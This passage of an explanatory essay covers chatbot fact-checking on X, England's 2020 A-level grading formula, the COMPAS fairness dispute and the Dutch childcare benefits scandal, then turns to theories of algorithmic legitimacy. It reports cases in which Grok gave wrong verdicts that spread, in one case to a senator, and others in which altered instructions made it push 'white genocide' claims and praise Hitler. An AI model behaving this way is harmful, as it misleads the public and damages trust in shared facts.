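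The before-and-after design had no comparison group that rated the headlines twice without consulting a bot, so some ratings might have changed anyway. The study also didn't control which headlines the bots got wrong. These were probably the harder ones, so the two columns of the table aren't directly comparable. It is still worrying that a wrong verdict on a true headline lowered trust by about as much as a correct one raised it.

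### The 2024 warning and later tests

An influential earlier experiment found that AI fact-checks could do harm. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023; published in *PNAS* in 2024), DeVerna, Yan and colleagues showed people headlines with fact-checks by ChatGPT. On the whole, the fact-checks did not make people better at telling true headlines from false ones. The version of ChatGPT they used called true headlines true only 15 percent of the time, and its mistakes influenced what people believed.

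That ChatGPT could not search the web, and participants saw only screenshots of its answers. In the 2026 experiments, the bots could search and people could ask them follow-up questions. He and colleagues think these differences, along with their use of recent headlines, explain why their bots helped. In both studies, people followed wrong verdicts, so the improvement comes largely from the bots being wrong less often.

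How often chatbots are wrong depends heavily on what they have to check. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated. Even models that could reason at length or search the web needed carefully selected evidence to do well. The test was demanding because the models had to match PolitiFact's rating on a six-label scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire".

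Chatbots did better against propaganda that others had already exposed. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports a test by NPR and the company NewsGuard that used false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and repeated them uncritically less often than search engines did, although the AI summaries above search results did worse.

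Breaking news is harder, since nobody may have checked the claim yet. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) analysed about 130,000 posts from the June 2025 war and found that Grok's verdicts were inconsistent. Grok had trouble with fake images and even with facts that others had confirmed. Its record in the 2026 Iran war was mixed, according to ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026), and it sometimes cited professional fact-checkers. If a bot mostly repeats what fact-checkers have published, it will be least reliable in the first hours of a dispute, when people most want a referee.

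### Grok beside Community Notes

X also has Community Notes, a system for judging disputed posts in which volunteers write short notes about them. Unlike Grok's answers, which need no one's approval, a note appears publicly only if contributors who usually disagree in their ratings find it helpful. The process is slow, but a published note has some support from more than one camp.

The two systems seldom deal with the same posts. Of the 69,157 posts in Bobek and colleagues' sample, only 4.9 percent received a note, and raters found 18.8 percent of those notes helpful enough to display. When a helpful note did appear, someone had usually already asked Grok. But few people read Grok's answers, as the typical one had 44 views and no likes or replies.

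These figures cover the spring of 2025, when many people were trying Grok for the first time. Bobek and colleagues did not check whether Grok's answers were right or what readers thought of them.

Wack and Warren collected a later and narrower set of requests, 47,899 posts from January and February 2026 that asked Grok whether something was true or correct, or told it to fact-check something. After they removed requests about deleted posts and about replies, 29,294 disputed posts remained. Only 3.3 percent of these displayed a Community Note.

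Of the posts on which Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged 51.4 percent to be true. X's rules don't allow Community Notes to display a note saying that a post is accurate, so all 2,981 such notes that contributors wrote on the disputed posts stayed hidden. A person who doubts a true post can therefore get reassurance from Grok but not from Community Notes.

That 51.4 percent is based on Grok's own verdicts, though. As a check, Wack and Warren gave a sample of the posts to a Perplexity model. When that model could reach a conclusion, it agreed with 84 percent of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80 percent of its "false" ones. Two chatbots can make the same mistake, however, especially if they search the same websites. The study also covers only two months of one platform and can't show whether anyone changed their mind.

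Only 30.4 percent of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8 percent referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest offered no evidence. So most people who received a verdict had little to check, though they could still accept or reject it based on whether they trusted Grok.

Grok may also be drawing people away from Community Notes. Indicator, a publication about online deception, describes a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou that uses the three months before Grok's launch to estimate what would have happened without it. In the three months after the launch, people requested, wrote and rated fewer notes than estimated. Three months is a short basis for a trend, and other changes on X that spring could have contributed. If Grok is responsible, it is partly replacing a slower system that requires agreement between camps.

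### When the owner changes the referee

People are more likely to accept a chatbot as a referee if neither side of the argument can change it. xAI can change Grok at any time, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, has taken sides in many of the arguments that people ask Grok to settle.

In May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. Arab News' *Grok shows ‘flaws’ in fact-checking Israel-Iran war* reports that xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification", and that Musk had himself baselessly accused South African leaders of "openly pushing for genocide" against the country's white minority. Critics could easily conclude that Musk had ordered the change, while people who trusted him could blame a rogue employee.

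xAI's explanation did not decide between them. "Unauthorized" means that somebody broke the company's rules, but an employee acting alone and an owner going around his own staff could both do that. The phrase also did not explain why a single change had been able to reach the public.

The following month, Musk himself complained about Grok's politics after it cited Media Matters, a liberal watchdog he was suing, as a source on misinformation. "Shame on you, Grok," he wrote. "Your sourcing is terrible." In his view, the chatbot's sources gave it a left-leaning bias. Anyone who agreed would see a later shift to the right as a repair, while his opponents would see it as tampering.

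In July, Grok praised Hitler in several posts after another update. xAI apologised and blamed a change to code outside the underlying language model. This was the second time in three months that the company had attributed an extreme political answer to a change nobody outside it had known about. The explanation may well be right, but people who already suspected deliberate control had little reason to doubt their theory because of either explanation.

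Before the US elections of November 2026, Convovo and Tapan Parikh, a professor at Cornell University, asked chatbots to recommend candidates in almost 500 races. Grok chose the Republican in 92 percent of them, while OpenAI's GPT tended to favor Democrats, according to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026). The researchers also found that some of Grok's requests contained extra instructions that users could not see.

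Grok's sources, which included conservative ones, may explain its choices as well as those instructions. Without web access, it refused to choose in 27 of 30 cases, which suggests that search results strongly influenced its choices, though a refusal doesn't reveal which candidate it would otherwise have picked. Researchers could separate the two causes by removing the extra instructions while keeping the search results fixed, then doing the reverse. Recommending a candidate is a different task from checking a fact, so a 92 percent lean does not mean that Grok's fact-checks favour Republicans to the same degree. In the 2025 data, they rated Republicans' posts inaccurate more often.

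Musk's opponents quote Grok too. In October 2026, the journalist Craig Unger published a post called *Even Grok Admits That X Is Promoting Lies*, about false accusations against Sherrod Brown, a Democratic candidate for the Senate. The word "even" implies that Grok's answer is more credible because it embarrasses Musk. The answer is strong evidence if Musk controls what Grok says, but otherwise it is just another chatbot reply, and a user could probably get a similar one about almost any company by asking leading questions. As with Grok's explanations of its suspension, there is no sign that it was based on inside information.

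### Whether a referee calms the argument

One small study suggests that people who use Grok to correct false claims on X get less abuse. *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* (Caramancion, 2026) compared 100 replies that corrected false claims about elections, vaccines, immigration, climate change and mass shootings. In 50 replies, people made the correction themselves, and 36 of these (72 percent) drew at least one personal attack within 24 hours. The other 50 quoted Grok or called on it, and none of these drew a personal attack.

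The difference is far too large to be due to chance, but Grok may not be the cause. People chose whether to use it, and those who did may already have been more polite. The Grok group also included users who had only asked whether a claim was true, which is less provoking than telling someone they are wrong.

Caramancion's selection of corrections may also be a problem, because it included only those that had received at least one reply. When someone tags Grok, the chatbot's own answer could meet that condition, so some of the 50 may have had no human reply. A fairer comparison would match corrections by wording and by the number of people who answered. It would also count insults aimed at Grok, since angry readers may have insulted the chatbot instead of the person who posted the correction.

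Even if Grok absorbs the hostility, people may still disagree as much as before. A wrong verdict can also start a new quarrel. Al Jazeera's *As millions adopt Grok to fact-check, misinformation abounds* reports that in 2025 Grok misdated photographs from Los Angeles that Gavin Newsom had shared, and users used its verdict against the account that had posted them.

In a similar case that October, the television channel MSNBC posted a video of a large No Kings protest in Boston. The video was real and new, but a proposed Community Note said it was from 2017. That's Nonsense's *Grok inspired Misinformation reveals a premature dependence on “fact Checking AI”* traces the mistake to Grok. Contributors never approved the note, but screenshots of it spread, and Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a post he later deleted, as CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) recounts. People accused MSNBC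 of manipulating the public.

So an answer that few people see in its original thread can still reach a senator. The Boston case also shows the value of requiring approval from several camps, because Community Notes kept the false note from appearing under the video. X has started combining the two methods by letting AI programs write notes that human contributors then rate. Indicator reports that by January 2026, these programs were writing about 18 percent of the notes that raters found helpful. This arrangement keeps much of the chatbot's speed, and neither Musk nor the person asking has the final say.

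On the present evidence, AI referees do more to correct individual beliefs than to end political arguments. Most people move towards a verdict even when it comes from a bot with different politics, which helps when the verdict is right. But they tend to choose a bot from their own side if they can, and Grok's name alone divided them. No study has yet followed opposing groups through a real dispute to see whether they ended up closer together. Researchers could test this by letting a chatbot answer in randomly chosen threads but not in others, then asking both sides what they believe and what they think of each other.

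Researchers could also test whether the reasons in a chatbot's answer can persuade people who distrust the chatbot. In the Boston dispute, people could settle the date without trusting Grok, MSNBC or a fact-checker. The 2017 footage came from the Women's March, which filled the same place in January, so anyone could compare the leaves on the trees.

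## What publishing the method does to a dispute

People could check the Boston video themselves, but they usually can't check a public decision until the authority publishes its method. How much publication helps depends on what they disagree about. The cleaner's neighbours could disagree about facts, such as whether the benefits software refuses part-time workers more often than other people. They could also disagree about intent, such as whether the council tuned the software to save money, or about values, such as how many honest tenants a city may wrongly cut off to catch a dishonest one.

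Most real disputes mix these, including the ones over exam grades in England, a risk score in American courts and childcare benefits in the Netherlands. The systems in all three cases should be much easier to explain than the large neural networks behind chatbots. England's exams regulator used a statistical formula, and the American score came from a questionnaire and criminal records. The Dutch tax office applied rigid rules, along with a risk model that learned from past applications.

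### How England calculated its A-level grades in 2020

English students take A-levels at 18, and universities use the grades to decide whom to admit. In March 2020 the government cancelled that summer's exams because of the pandemic. Ministers told Ofqual, the exams regulator, to keep results similar to those of earlier years as far as possible. Ofqual asked teachers to estimate the grade each student would most likely have achieved and to rank the students in each subject.

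The teachers' grades were implausibly high overall. Of all the grades, 13.9 percent would have been an A*, the top grade, compared with 7.7 percent in 2019. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) explains that teachers rank students more accurately than they predict grades, and that some schools had been more generous than others. So a student with a strict teacher could have lost a university place to an equally good student with a lenient one.

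So Ofqual kept the rankings and, in most classes, replaced the grades. Its example is a school with 35 students in one subject. These steps decide how many of them get a B or better:

1. Look up the school's past results. In the previous three years, 42.7 percent of its students in the subject got a B or better.
2. Work out what those past students' GCSE results (from exams at 16) would have predicted, going by students across the country. The answer is 38.3 percent.
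3. Make the same prediction for this year's students. The answer is 43.7 percent, so this year's group looks stronger.
4. Add the difference to the school's past results, after scaling it down to allow for students without GCSE records. In the example, 89 percent of this year's students have them:

42.7 + 0.89 × (43.7 − 38.3) = 47.5 percent

5. Hand out the grades in the order of the teachers' ranking. Since 47.5 percent of 35 is 16.6, the top 17 students get a B or better.
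6. Move some students who are close to a grade boundary up or down, so that the national results come out as predicted.

This calculation does not use the teachers' grades. Unless the last step changes her grade, the student ranked 18th gets a C even if her teacher gave her an A. The student ranked last gets a U, which is a fail, because the school's record predicts that about 3 percent will fail. If nobody at a school had earned an A* for three years, and this year's students had much the same GCSE results as before, the predicted share of A* grades would be zero, so even the best student the school had ever taught could hardly get one.

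Past results are a poor guide to how very small classes will do, so Ofqual made an exception for them. In a school with steady numbers, students kept their teachers' grades in subjects taken by three or fewer students a year. The formula alone decided the results in subjects with ten or more students a year. For class sizes in between, Ofqual combined the teachers' grades with the formula's results. With six students a year, for example, the teachers' grades counted for 60 percent.

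### Who gained and who lost

The method lowered 39.1 percent of the teachers' grades, about 281,000 in all, and raised 2.2 percent. Nearly all the changes were by a single grade. The formula cut the share of grades at A or above from the teachers' 37.7 percent to 27.6 percent, which was still higher than the 25.2 percent awarded the year before, in 2019. Ofqual could truthfully describe the results as generous, even though many students could rightly complain that a formula had marked them down.

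| Type of school | A or above, 2019 | A or above, 2020 formula | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private schools | 43.9% | 48.6% | +4.7 |
| Comprehensives | 19.8% | 21.8% | +2.0 |
| Academies | 23.6% | 25.3% | +1.7 |
| Selective state schools | 36.0% | 37.2% | +1.2 |
| Sixth-form and further education colleges | 20.5% | 20.8% | +0.3 |

Private schools gained the most, probably because of the exception for small classes. They tend to have small classes, while colleges often teach large ones. In music, where 69 percent of schools had very small groups, the share of grades at A or above rose by 16.5 percentage points. In sociology, where only 11 percent of schools did, it rose by 0.2.

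The gap between private schools and comprehensives looks smaller if one compares each with its own 2019 results. Private schools had about 11 percent more top grades, and comprehensives about 10 percent more. Colleges gained almost nothing on either measure.

Ofqual's own analysis found no evidence that the process had introduced bias against any social group. This finding is compatible with the students' main complaint, because a formula that carries each school's past results forward can leave the gaps between groups unchanged and still be unfair to a bright student at a weak school.

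Ofqual's accuracy tests did not answer the complaint either. Ofqual tested the formula on 2019 data, leaving out schools with fewer than ten entrants. In 51 of the 55 subjects tested, the formula put more than 90 percent of students within one grade of their real result. But the tests assumed that teachers would rank their students perfectly, and they counted a C as within one grade of a B, although a student who needed a B for a university place could easily lose it with a C.

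### A rule that everyone could object to

People had apparently raised this problem before the results came out. Emails obtained by John Dickens of Schools Week include an objection that students would be judged "on their schools' prior attainment and not on individual merit". Ofqual had by then confirmed that it would use schools' past results. It published the full method on 13 August, the day students got their grades.

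Students protested in London and other cities over the following days, some chanting against "the algorithm". On 17 August, four days after results day, Ofqual and the government dropped the formula. Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) records that each student instead received the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one.

Ofqual had published the rule, so people who had never met could make the same complaint. A student in Leeds and a student in Plymouth could both say that their grade depended on how strangers had done at their school in earlier years. They did not have to guess how the formula worked or agree about the minister's motives. They could also make the same simple demand, which was to use the teachers' grades.

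Other factors besides publication helped end the rule quickly. Hundreds of thousands of students got their results on the same morning and could compare them with what their teachers had expected. University places depended on a quick answer. Scotland had dropped a similar adjustment two days before the English results came out, and the government had a complete set of replacement grades ready. A published rule with no obvious substitute might have lasted much longer.

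Giving up the formula also brought back the problem it was meant to solve. Students with strict teachers were again at a disadvantage, and at least 37.7 percent of grades were now A or above. Ofqual's *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020* found that average grades rose most at schools with weaker past results, probably because their students had more room to move up. In 2021 teachers decided the grades without a formula of this kind, and exams returned in 2022.

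### Two measures of a fair risk score

COMPAS is a score that estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to offend again. Its maker, Northpointe (now Equivant), based the score on 137 questions, which defendants answered or staff filled in from criminal records. Courts can use such scores when deciding bail, parole or, in some American states, a sentence.

In 2016 the newsroom ProPublica obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people in Broward County, Florida, and checked which of them police had arrested again within two years. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* concluded that the score was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe disagreed, and both sides could cite the same records. The table groups medium and high scores as "high risk".

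| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Rated high risk, among those who did not reoffend | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Rated low risk, among those who did reoffend | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Reoffended, among those rated high risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica relied on the first two rows. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high-risk, while among those who did, white defendants were more likely to have been rated low-risk. ProPublica also reported that, after controlling for criminal history, age and gender, Black defendants were 45 percent more likely to get a higher risk score.

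Northpointe relied on the last row. A high-risk rating meant roughly the same chance of a new arrest regardless of the defendant's race, so a judge could read it the same way for everyone. The overall error rate was also about the same for both groups, according to Privacy International's *ProPublica analysis finds bias in COMPAS criminal justice risk scoring system*.

### Why the two measures conflict

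Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two sides were asking for things that no such score could deliver together. The proof is a single identity:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The terms are shares of people within one group:

- **FPR**, the false positive rate, is the share rated high risk among people who do not reoffend.
- **p**, the base rate, is the share of the whole group who reoffend.
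- **PPV**, the positive predictive value, is the share who reoffend among people rated high risk.
- **FNR**, the false negative rate, is the share rated low risk among people who do reoffend.

Suppose that half of one group reoffends and 40 percent of another. The score works equally well for both in Northpointe's sense, because 60 percent of the people it rates high risk reoffend (PPV = 0.6). It also misses the same share of reoffenders in each, 35 percent (FNR = 0.35). With 1,000 people in each group, the numbers work out like this:

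| | Base rate of 50% | Base rate of 40% |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 400 |
| Reoffenders rated high risk (65%) | 325 | 260 |
| Everyone rated high risk | 542 | 433 |
| Rated high risk, but do not reoffend | 217 | 173 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 600 |
| False positive rate | 43% | 29% |

The identity gives the same answers. For the first group it is 0.5/0.5 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.65, or about 0.43, and for the second it is 0.4/0.6 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.65, or about 0.29. The difference comes from the groups' reoffending rates, not from anyone treating them differently. The first group has more reoffenders, so the score rates more of its members high risk, including more who don't reoffend. It also has fewer members who don't reoffend, so the people wrongly rated high risk make up a larger share of them.

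Lowering the first group's false positive rate to 29 percent would sacrifice another kind of equality. If a high-risk rating still meant a 60 percent chance of reoffending in both groups, the score would miss 57 percent of the first group's reoffenders instead of 35 percent. If it still missed only 35 percent, a high-risk rating would mean a 69 percent chance of reoffending in the first group and 60 percent in the second. The conflict disappears only when the groups reoffend at the same rate or the score never wrongly rates anyone high risk.

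In the Broward County data, the base rates were 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white ones. With these and the other reported figures, the identity gives false positive rates of about 44 and 23 percent, very close to ProPublica's. Critics had complained that ProPublica set the cut-off for "high risk" too low, but Chouldechova also found a large gap at a higher one.

### What more disclosure could have settled

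Northpointe told ProPublica that its formula included factors such as education and employment, but kept the calculations secret. Publishing them would have answered some questions. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, an attempt to reconstruct parts of the formula from public records, contradicts some of ProPublica's assumptions about it and suggests that officials may often have miscalculated people's scores. A defendant who knew the formula could have checked her own score for a mistake that might otherwise have led to extra years in prison.

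ProPublica had published its data, which helped others correct its errors. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that the newsroom had kept too many reoffenders in its files. The mistake inflated the base rates but made little difference to the false positive rates at the centre of the argument.

Publishing the complete formula could not have settled which measure of fairness should take priority. Each side could accept every number in the tables above and still disagree. ProPublica's measure matters most to a defendant who would never have reoffended and wants to be no more likely to be wrongly labeled than anyone else in her position. Northpointe's matters most to a judge, who has only the score and needs it to mean the same thing for every defendant. Chouldechova points out that fairness is a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one.

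Which errors matter most may depend on what officials do with the score. If a high rating leads to a longer sentence, false positives do serious harm, and a large racial gap in them is hard to defend. If a high rating leads to drug treatment or help finding a job, people may worry more about those who needed help and got a low rating.

The formula also could not settle whether police arrest Black people more often than white people for the same conduct, which matters because the records show only arrests. If police do, some of the difference in base rates comes from policing, and the last row of the Broward County table is less reassuring than it looks. Answering the question would take good evidence about unrecorded crime.

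Researchers now widely use the Broward County data to test definitions of fairness. The argument has become much clearer since 2016, but the two measures still conflict, and nobody has found a mathematical reason to prefer one to the other.

### Cut off in groups, heard one by one

The Dutch government helps parents pay for childcare. About 583,000 households were receiving this benefit when the country's data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, investigated it. Parents got the money in advance, and the tax office often checked their claims afterwards, in the early years sometimes as much as five years later.

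The Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a parliamentary inquiry, describes how an "all or nothing" approach made small mistakes ruinous. A missing signature or an unpaid part of the parents' own contribution could cost a family the whole year's benefit. If a mother received 10,000 euros and fell 200 euros short on her own share, she could have to repay all 10,000, although she had already spent the money on childcare.

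A risk model selected applications for extra checks. It learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications and used several dozen indicators, including whether the applicant was Dutch. Separately, a fraud team investigated childcare agencies, and the tax office stopped payments to whole groups of parents who used a suspect agency. Officials assumed that 80 percent of these parents were in the wrong, but the inquiry found no figures to support this.

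Although the tax office had treated the parents as a group, each family had to object individually, often without a clear explanation of what it had done wrong, and officials handled the objections far too slowly. If officials suspected "malice or gross negligence", the family also lost the right to an affordable repayment plan. From 2012 to 2019, officials applied this label to between 25,000 and 35,000 people. A later check of a random sample found the label unjustified in 94 percent of cases by 2020 standards.

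### Whether isolation delayed a shared account

England gave up its formula in four days, while the Dutch tax office kept its "all or nothing" approach from 2009 until 2019. One possible reason for the difference is that each Dutch family saw only its own letter and its own supposed mistake, so nobody could easily tell a harsh policy from bad luck.

The inquiry's findings partly support this. Ministers received complaints for years but mostly thought they were isolated incidents. In 2017 the National Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, reported on 232 families from a single fraud investigation. The junior finance minister, Menno Snel, believed this case was exceptional and only began to doubt that in March 2019. That summer, journalists' questions and cases collected by the Socialist Party helped reveal the wider pattern. The official account changed within months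 after people had compared enough cases.

But many people could have seen the pattern much earlier. Parents who used the same agency had that in common from the start, and parliament discussed one such group as early as 2011. The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, heard appeals from many families and upheld the "all or nothing" approach until October 2019. Its rulings made the rule public, at least to lawyers. The government's legal adviser had pointed out in 2009 that the law allowed a milder reading.

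Officials also withheld information. In March 2017 a tax office adviser wrote a memo recommending compensation for the families in the Ombudsman's case. Managers did not follow the advice, ministers did not hear of it, and parliament got the full memo only after the inquiry read part of it aloud at a hearing in 2020. The chairman of the data protection authority also said "we were misled several times", according to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020).

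Isolation therefore probably delayed a shared account, but it can't by itself explain a ten-year delay. The inquiry put more weight on a political climate in which mistakes were treated as fraud, on ministries that left the problem to each other, and on courts that failed to protect people. No study compares families who could find one another with similar families who could not, so the size of the effect is unknown. The contrast with England is weak evidence at best, because English students all got their grades on the same day and already had an alternative they could demand.

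### What the Dutch investigations found

In July 2020 the data protection authority called the tax office's use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. In December the parliamentary inquiry concluded that the tax office, the lawmakers and the courts had all breached basic principles of the rule of law. The whole cabinet resigned in January 2021 over the scandal, in which at least 10,000 people were branded as fraudsters (DutchNews, *Full-scale parliamentary inquiry into child benefits scandal*, 2021). In November the authority fined the finance minister 2.75 million euros (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Besluit tot boeteoplegging*, 2021).

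A second inquiry, by the Dutch House of Representatives, examined how this could have happened. Its report, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and justice", 2024), found that all three branches of government had failed to see that they were treating citizens unjustly. It also blamed members of parliament and journalists for pushing a tough line on fraud, and warned that the same patterns persisted.

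Agreement about the injustice has not brought quick redress. DutchNews' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) reported that many parents were still waiting for effective compensation in February 2024. One couple, Jurgen and Gerda Deceuninck, were still trying to get their children back from foster care. The authorities had taken between 2,000 and 3,000 children from parents affected by the scandal, and an official committee concluded in 2025 that the scandal had played a crucial part in the removals (DutchNews' *Children of benefit scandal parents still pay the price* (2025)). The committee had spoken to only 35 of the children and 61 parents, all volunteers, so it could not say how many of the other removals the debts had caused. The government accepted that the children had suffered first from the false claims against their families and then from being placed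 in care (Government of the Netherlands' *Government acknowledges additional suffering of children placed in care* (2025)).

The tax office's other algorithms are now in dispute. In October 2025 the news site Follow the Money reported that the data protection authority considered more than 50 of them illegal. The tax office called this exaggerated, because the authority's letter had only questioned whether the algorithms complied with the law (Bits of Freedom, *How the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens became a consultant to the Internal Revenue Service*, 2025). The tax office then submitted a plan for testing its selection tools, which the authority assessed in February 2026 (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Beoordeling Plan van Aanpak*, 2026).

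### Facts, intent and values

Each of the three cases involved a different mixture of disagreements:

| | Facts | Intent | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-level grades | Which schools lost most, and why | Mostly public, since ministers had openly asked for stable results | Whether a student's grade may depend on her school's record |
| COMPAS | What the formula contained, and whether arrests measure crime | A side issue, since the error gap needed no hostile motive | Which kind of error should be equal between groups |
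| Dutch childcare benefits | How many parents had committed fraud, and whether nationality counted | Whether officials meant to target foreigners, save money or clear a backlog | How much harm to honest parents is acceptable in fighting fraud |

Disclosure works best in disputes about facts. The figure of 94 percent made it very hard to keep describing the families as fraudsters, and the regulator's investigation ended the argument over whether the tax office had used nationality. But the disclosure has to include the right facts. The risk model's code might have shown that it used nationality, but not that officials were cutting off whole groups of parents without looking at their files.

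Evidence of intent usually comes from memos and budgets. The Dutch tax office got 25 million euros for extra checks on the understanding that it would recoup the same amount every year by cutting wrongly awarded benefits. This gave it a reason to find mistakes even if nobody wanted to hurt innocent parents. A 2016 memo proposed labelling everyone who owed more than 3,000 euros as malicious or grossly negligent, without any check, to clear 7,000 requests for repayment plans quickly. The inquiry could not establish what became of the proposal, but it suggests that convenience was a motive, which the harshest critics of either the parents or the tax office might not have guessed. None of this rules out prejudice against foreigners among officials.

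When people disagree about values, publishing the method can at most show them exactly what they disagree about. That was still progress in the COMPAS dispute, because both sides could stop arguing over whose figures were wrong. In England the disagreement over values also remained, and the protests ended because the government gave the students what they wanted. Anyone who thought keeping grades comparable from year to year mattered more than any one student's result had no reason to change their mind.

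Where values are at stake, someone with the authority to choose has to do so, and give reasons that the losing side could accept, as public reason demands. It helps to choose early. Before buying a risk score, a county could decide which errors it most wants to equalise and publish that decision with the expected error rates for each group. Residents could then argue about the choice before anyone went to prison because of it.

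## What reasons a public authority owes

A county that chooses which errors its risk score should equalise still has to defend that choice to residents who wanted a different one. It can't satisfy everyone, since some residents object to all risk scores and others want judges to jail anyone with a record. The American philosopher John Rawls gave the best-known account of what it owes them.

### Reasons that opponents could accept

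Rawls thought that free people who reason carefully will still hold different religious and moral views, although the same laws bind them all. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he argued that those who hold public power should justify its most basic uses by values that all reasonable citizens can share, such as equal liberty and fair opportunity. *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* (Binns, 2017) illustrates the idea with an example from the philosopher David Estlund. Even if the Pope had a direct line to God, a state could not justify coercing atheists by citing Catholic doctrine, because they could reasonably reject it.

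Rawls meant public reason to apply to questions about constitutions and basic justice, and mainly to judges, officials and candidates for office. Binns extends it to anyone who uses algorithms to make decisions about people, though he accepts that governments may have to meet a stricter standard than companies. He argues that these algorithms always contain assumptions about what counts as good evidence and what is fair, so their operators have to defend those assumptions as well as the outputs, on grounds that all reasonable people could accept.

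Binns mentions online lenders that look at whether applicants use capital letters correctly. Suppose the cleaner's city does the same with benefit claims. In its old files, 3 percent of tidy forms contained a false claim, compared with 6 percent of untidy ones. The software therefore refuses borderline claims made on untidy forms, including the cleaner's.

The city can point out that untidy forms are false twice as often as tidy ones, but she can correctly reply that 94 percent of the people who send untidy forms are honest. The city has also assumed that it may act on a correlation without knowing the cause and treat her according to how other people behaved. She could reasonably reject both assumptions, especially if she learned the language as an adult and her use of capitals reflects her schooling.

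A better argument for the city is that honest tenants also want public money to go to people who qualify for it, so she could accept closer checks on riskier claims. The statistic would then support using the software to decide to ask her for a payslip, which would take her ten minutes and clear her, but not to stop her rent money.

Binns warns that accountability could become a formality if the city's standards always prevailed. But if the claimant's standards always prevailed, anyone with unusual beliefs could veto even a careful and accurate system. Public reason therefore limits complaints as well. For example, a tenant whom landlords used to favour for his religion could not object that new scoring software had stopped favouring him.

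This test is better at ruling out bad reasons than at choosing between good ones. For example, a reasonable person could accept either measure of fairness in the COMPAS dispute. Binns leaves the exact content of the shared principles to discussion among equal citizens.

The test also doesn't require people to understand every calculation. Someone judging a search engine may care more about whether it favours popular or authentic results than about how it finds them. But Binns thinks that if an agency can say only that a neural network produced a decision, people may conclude that the agency has failed to justify it.

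### The threat of algocracy

Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, makes a broader argument about what opacity does to government. He uses "algocracy" for a system in which algorithms structure and limit how people take part in decisions, even if officials remain involved. His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A legitimate way of making public decisions must let people take part in it and understand it.
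2. Growing reliance on algorithmic systems leaves less room for people to do either.
3. Reliance on these systems therefore threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher supports the first premise by arguing that legitimacy depends on both results and procedures. If only results counted, a court could mistreat witnesses whenever that produced more accurate verdicts. If only procedures counted, people would have to accept a respectful process that reliably led to terrible decisions.

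Danaher also draws on Estlund's argument against epistocracy, or rule by those who know best. Estlund argues that even if some decisions are better than others and some people are better at finding them, it doesn't follow that those people should rule. The public must be able to understand and accept the reasons for a decision, and the experts may be unable to provide such reasons. Danaher thinks the same objection applies when people defer to an algorithm because it seems to make better decisions.

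To support the second premise, Danaher describes how Amazon stocks some of its warehouses. Software puts each item wherever there is space, so a book may sit next to a kettle, and workers need the software to find anything. They understand that the arrangement saves space and time, but nobody can keep track of it. Danaher fears that public decisions could become just as hard to follow as governments add useful programs one at a time. Even if governments overcame trade secrecy and the difficulty of interpreting machine learning, each new program would still interact with many older ones.

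Danaher argues that a state which treats citizens as moral equals must let them examine the factors behind its decisions, though not every technical detail. He rejects the possible defense that people need to know only a program's general purpose, such as finding likely tax evaders.

Danaher's argument is weakest on how much understanding legitimacy requires. Few people understand their country's tax code, and hardly any government would be legitimate if everyone had to understand everything that governs them. The argument works better if legitimacy comes in degrees and opacity lowers it. This fits Danaher's view that the benefits may outweigh the loss. An understaffed tax office might recover money for public services with such a program, and automation might protect minorities from officials' prejudices if its designers took care not to build those prejudices in.

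### Whether opacity itself is the problem

Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, replies that Danaher oversimplifies. Opacity can make government less legitimate, but only because it leads to violations of the public's rights or of duties owed to the public. A city could time its traffic lights with a program that no driver understands, probably without violating anyone's rights. But if the city refused the cleaner's claim in a way that left her unable to answer the case against her, it would violate her right to a fair hearing.

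This correction is useful because it directs attention to what the opacity prevents people from doing. Volkov also argues that algorithmic decision-makers do not seem to be subject to these duties in the relevant sense. If so, the usual standards of legitimacy would apply to them with less force, and critics of rule by algorithm would need new arguments.

That step matters most for an imagined state governed by an algorithm. In the disputes over exam grades and childcare benefits, officials chose the system, and using it did not release them from their duties. A benefits office that buys software still owes the cleaner a fair hearing.

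Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) argue in *What we owe to decision-subjects* that decision-makers owe people consideration, both in what they believe about them and in how they act, and that using automated systems sometimes violates this duty. If the office can't tell which facts about the cleaner counted, it can hardly know whether it has considered her properly. It may then have wronged her even if it was right to refuse her claim.

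### Who is owed an explanation

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, in *The Right to Explanation* (2022), argues that people have a right to explanations because they need them to speak up for their own interests. The cleaner needs to know how the rules work so that she can plan, for example by turning down an extra shift that would cost her the benefit. If she is refused, she needs to know what happened so that she can spot a mistake and hold someone responsible.

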